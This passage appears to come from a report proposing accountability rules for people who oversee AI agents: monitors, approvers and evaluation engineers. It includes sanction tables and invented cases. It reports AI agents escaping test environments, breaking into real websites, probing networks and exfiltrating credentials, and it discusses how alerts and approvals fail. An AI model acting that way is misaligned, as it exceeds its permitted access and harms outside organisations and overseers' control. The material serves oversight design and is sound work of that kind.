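Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner", according to Pearlman. But a company can only report what it has found. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's first company-wide review of its tests omitted some sessions and so missed a January incident, which the company disclosed in September. Google says it notified three real organisations whose systems its Gemini model entered during a test in May, but it did not at first announce this because it judged that they had suffered no damage. Raftari describes new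 technical controls at Anthropic but no penalties for staff at either company.

The lack of public penalties might reflect a just culture, private discipline or a reluctance to admit fault, and outsiders can't tell which. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, but for how they handled information.

### One scheme for three roles

The scheme below covers staff who monitor training and evaluation runs on call, staff who approve an agent's actions, and engineers who configure evaluations. It combines rules from aviation, medicine and nuclear power with OpenAI's pause rule. Nobody has tried it, and its numbers are starting points that an organisation should adjust after a trial.

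Raftari describes three ways human oversight becomes nominal. An agent may do harm before a decision to stop it takes effect, which is the main danger for the monitor. People may routinely confirm whatever an agent proposes, which is the main danger for the approver. And when a developer, a contractor and an infrastructure team share an evaluation, the engineer who configures it may assume that someone else has checked the boundary.

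Recent accidents suggest that this engineer should compare the names of her test targets with real domains. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Irregular, a security firm, in an environment mistakenly connected to the internet. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. Raftari reports similar coincidences of names in tests of Anthropic's and Google's models. After three such cases, neither an engineer who has never made this check nor a manager who never asked her to can call the risk unforeseeable.

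The supervisor should also look for tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI considers them a significant reason why the agents probed the network, so agents need a way to report that they are stuck.

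| | On-call monitor | Approver of agent actions | Engineer who configures an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Answer a page within five minutes. Check for outside contact and for earlier reports of the same behaviour. Pause the run unless she can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Read every action that deletes data, spends money or affects another organisation, up to a limit from a timed trial | Before each run, try every known route to the internet from inside the test. Compare target names with real domains. Flag unsolved tasks |
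| Power she holds without asking | Pause any run | Reject any action, and stop at the limit | Delay the run |
| Whom she tells about a live hazard | The incident lead, by phone | The duty manager | The security lead |
| Route back after a removal | Work through ten replayed alerts, some harmless, then four shifts beside another monitor | Pass a seeded test with rare, unannounced errors | Find the planted leaks in three practice environments, then have a colleague check her next five runs |
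| Her manager's matching duty | Test the stop button monthly, share alert histories between teams, and accept the cost of pauses made in good faith | Time trained staff before setting a workload, and never penalise anyone for stopping at the limit | Leave time for the checks in the schedule, and name whoever must fix a failed one |

#### Reporting a mistake

Overseers report a live hazard immediately to the person listed in the table. They report their own mistakes and near misses separately, to a safety officer outside their line of management, who keeps the reports out of disciplinary files and tells each reporter within ten working days what the organisation did in response. An overseer who reports her own shortcut within two working days, and before anyone asks about it, gets coaching if she would otherwise have received a warning. She can use this protection once a year.

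#### Classes of conduct

The same four classes apply to everyone. A manager who breaks a duty in the last row of the table goes through the same steps as an overseer.

| Class | Monitor | Approver | Engineer | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Does the checks and wrongly concludes that an alert is false | Reads an action and misses the problem | Runs every check and misreads one result | No sanction. Fix whatever made the error easy |
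| Shortcut | Skips a check because alerts are usually false | Approves a batch unread because it looks routine | Reuses last week's test results | Coaching |
| Recklessness | Leaves a run going after confirming that an agent has broken into another company | Approves unread, knowing that the agent is deleting live data | Starts a run on a network she knows is open | Final written warning and removal until she passes the route back |
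| Falsification | Enters a false time in the alert log | Invents the result of a check | Edits a failed test to show a pass | Removal from the role, or dismissal |

Sometimes people unintentionally overlook a danger that their training covered. The scheme groups these lapses with shortcuts, because coaching suits both. If their peers tend to overlook the same danger, the lapse counts as an honest error instead.

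A second shortcut within a year of coaching leads to a written warning that lasts six months. A third, while that warning is current, leads to a final warning that lasts twelve months and the loss of some authority. For example, a monitor might no longer be allowed to close alerts alone. Another shortcut while the final warning is current leads to removal from the role. Honest errors never count toward these sanctions.

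Contractors get the same steps, notice and hearing as employees. The contract with their agency has to guarantee this, because otherwise the company can avoid the procedure by asking the agency to send somebody else.

### Three invented cases

The cases take place in 2027 at a developer that has adopted the scheme.

#### An honest miss

Gwen configures a test of hacking ability that contains 40 fictional companies. On 2 March she runs every check on her list. Her attempts to reach the internet fail, as they should. The name checker flags six of the 40 names as possible real businesses, and she changes five. The sixth is on a line that runs off the edge of the window, and she misses it.

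At 14:10 the next day, the model reaches the internet through the server that supplies software packages, a route that wasn't on Gwen's list, and logs into a real furniture shop's website by guessing a password. An alert reaches the monitor at 14:25, and he pauses the run at 14:40. At 16:00 Gwen tells the security lead that she may have misread the names. The incident lead phones the shop that evening, before anyone knows what the model read, because the shop should change its password at once.

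Investigators show Gwen's screen to 20 engineers from other teams and ask them to check the names. Twelve miss the same line. The true share of engineers who would miss it could be between 36% and 81%, but the mistake is plainly common. On 12 March the investigators class Gwen's mistake as an honest error. She receives no sanction or retraining, and her file doesn't mention the incident. Retraining would be pointless when most of the engineers made the same mistake, so the company fixes the window.

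The security lead wrote the list of routes and left out the package server. He should have included it, because OpenAI had publicly described agents escaping through one the previous August. He didn't know he was taking a risk, but identifying this one was part of his job. When the investigators ask security leads on other teams for their lists, most include the package server. He gets coaching and adds it to his list.

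#### Bulk approval under a quota

Owen, a contractor, approves the actions of an agent that maintains a hotel chain's booking records. A timed trial in January found that a careful approver needs an average of 70 seconds per action, so the limit is 360 actions in a seven-hour day. On 1 April his manager, Denise, replaces the limit with a quota of 600 a day because her director wants a backlog cleared by the end of May. She says she may not renew contractors who fall short. At 70 seconds each, 600 actions would take 11 hours and 40 minutes.

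Owen emails her on 12 April and again on 3 May to say that he is approving deletions unread. She tells him to do what he can. On 14 May he approves his last 150 actions in 12 minutes, about five seconds each, and one of them deletes the bookings of 90 guests. Backups restore all but a day's worth of the bookings.

The approval log shows that seven of the team's nine approvers had similar runs of five-second approvals that month. Owen knowingly broke the rule to read everything, but he couldn't both follow it and meet the quota. He had the right to stop at 360, but Denise had set a penalty for doing so. Investigators ask why he didn't go to the safety officer, and he says nobody had told the contractors that they could. On 28 May they decide against any sanction, and he goes back to the old limit. The company tells its contractors about the safety officer.

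Denise's conduct is worse. She had learned from two emails that people were approving deletions without reading them, but she kept a penalty for using the safeguard that would have stopped it. After a hearing, the panel classes this as reckless and gives her a final written warning. Another manager sets workloads until Denise has run a timed trial properly and shown that she will keep to its result.

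She appeals, arguing that the director set the deadline. The appeal fails because she never showed him the trial results or Owen's emails, but he receives coaching for setting a deadline without asking how it would affect the reviews. Two other managers had also exceeded their limits. Nobody had complained to them and they had threatened no one, so they get coaching too.

#### A disabled alert

Martin is on call on the night of 8 September. An alert for contact with outside websites gives 31 false alarms before 01:45. Under the rules he should phone an engineer, but he switches the alert off himself. At 03:10 an agent in a training run uploads internal test files to a public file-sharing site, and no alert sounds.

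The day monitor notices the traffic at 07:30 and tells Martin, who switches the alert back on at 07:50 and writes in the handover log that it was working all night. His colleagues spend three hours looking for a fault in the alert software before they find the settings record, which monitors can't edit. On 10 September the company takes him off call on full pay.

Investigators treat Martin's two acts separately. They give 20 monitors at another site a file that stops at 01:45. Eight switch the alert off, as Martin did, and the other 12 phone the engineer or pause the runs. Martin believed the alert was faulty and had never received coaching, so switching it off is a first shortcut. If he had written "I switched it off at 01:45", he would have faced a conversation with his manager.

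The false entry counts as falsification. He receives written notice and the evidence on 14 September and attends a hearing with a union representative on 23 September. Four days later, two panel members from outside his department remove him from the role. They don't dismiss him, because he admitted the entry when investigators first showed him the settings record and nobody found another false one. They decide a warning alone isn't enough because the day team has to act on what the night monitor writes. He can apply to return after a year, and the panel would want him to have spent that year in a job where someone can verify his records.

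Engineers had known about the faulty alert for 12 days, and his manager had put the repair at the bottom of the list, so she receives coaching. From then on, an engineer is assigned within a day to any alert that goes off wrongly more than ten times in a shift.

### Signs that the scheme is failing

A fall in self-reported mistakes is a bad sign if audits keep finding as many errors as before. Suppose overseers report 24 mistakes in one quarter and 9 in the next, while each quarter's audit of 500 approvals finds 20 errors. A fall that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if people were as willing to report as before. A fall from 12 to 8 would happen by chance about 25% of the time, so a small office should wait for more data. The audit has to draw on all the records, or it may miss whole sessions, as Anthropic's first review did.

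Overseers may also protect themselves by stopping everything. A rule like OpenAI's encourages this because it requires proof only for a decision to continue. The extra pauses may still be worthwhile, since even an alert that is probably false can justify stopping a run if a real problem would do enough harm.

The organisation should worry when monitors pause runs without investigating them. A monitor who stops 40 runs in a row within a minute of each alert, without checking any of them for outside contact, is no longer exercising judgment. The equivalent sign in approvers is that they reject more sound actions. If either pattern appears after a colleague is sanctioned, the sanction has probably taught people to avoid blame. The safety officer can counter this by circulating anonymous accounts of cases where someone decided to let an agent continue, the outcome was bad, and the person was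 not sanctioned.

If the whole team's miss rate on seeded tests rises from 5% to 12%, sanctions and individual retraining are unlikely to help, and the organisation should look at the workload and at recent changes to the agent. If overseers catch 95% of planted errors but audits show that they miss half of the similar real ones, they have learned to recognise the planted ones.

Sanctions may also fall disproportionately on junior staff or contractors. To check, the company should compare each group's share of sanctions with its share of the lapses that random audits find, not its share of headcount, since one group may do riskier work. Suppose contractors commit 45% of the lapses that audits find but receive eight of the year's ten warnings. If warnings were given in proportion to lapses, contractors would have less than a 3% chance of receiving eight or more. The company should also count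 contracts that it ended early or didn't renew after an error, because those never appear in a list of sanctions.

Some evidence suggests that most causes do not lie with front-line staff. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI systems involved in workplace incidents with what 202 workers and 197 developers said they wanted from such systems. It attributed 74% of the mismatches with what workers wanted to developers' design preferences. The figure is rough, because the surveyed developers had not necessarily built the systems involved and a language model did much of the classification. But if an organisation has used the scheme for two years and never sanctioned a manager or an engineer, its investigators are probably starting their lists of decisions too late.

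### When agents act faster than people can review

An overseer can prevent harm only if the alert, her decision and the stop together take less time than the agent needs to cause it. Raftari proposes testing this by comparing the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time that alerts and stops take under a realistic workload:

*alert time* + *decision time* + *stop time* < *shortest time to harm*

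The Hugging Face break-in shows how quickly harm can occur. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent uploaded a malicious file at 04:35 on 11 July. Three minutes later, Hugging Face's server returned confidential configuration data, and by 05:04 its credentials were on the agents' message board. OpenAI's new rules allow up to 30 minutes for the notification and another 30 for the decision, so staff who first learned of the problem from that upload could follow the rules and still be half an hour late. Staff would have had a better chance of acting in time with an earlier warning, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged them more than a day before the breach. An overseer can fairly be held accountable for missing such an alert, but not for failing to stop the breach in the three minutes after the upload.

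Approvers would run out of time even sooner. After the break-in, a program that one agent had installed on Hugging Face's servers checked for new commands every five seconds. If 100 agents each took an action every five seconds, they would take 576,000 in an eight-hour shift. At Owen's limit of 360 per approver per shift, reading them all would take 1,600 approvers.

For monitors, the scheme would have to change so that software stops a run first and a person then decides, without time pressure, whether to restart it. She would be accountable for her reasons for restarting, and Raftari would require a test showing that the fix addresses the cause. OpenAI's plan to end evaluations when nobody answers a page is a partial step toward this.

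Approvers would sign off on limits before the agent starts, instead of reviewing each action, and would be accountable for those limits. The limits would cover, for example, which systems the agent may access, what it may do there, which credentials it holds and when its permission expires. Seeded tests would plant a gap in a draft set of limits instead of a bad action in a queue.

The engineer's role would grow most, because she would also have to test the automatic stop. Switching it off without authorisation would count as recklessness unless the stop itself was causing harm. Her manager would measure the times in the inequality every month. If people could no longer act in time, the manager would remove human review in writing from the organisation's list of safeguards, so that nobody could later blame a monitor for failing to provide it.

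Automatic stops will end some harmless runs, and they may make a test of hacking ability less informative. People who rarely have to step in may also get worse at it, so they will need more practice on replayed incidents. Raftari presents the benefits of automatic stops as hypotheses for experiments to test.

Someone also has to choose how suspicious an action must be before the software stops it. If an engineer sets that threshold too high in January, agents could break into another company in June without anyone on shift having made a decision. Investigators would have to start their timeline with the engineer's decision in January.
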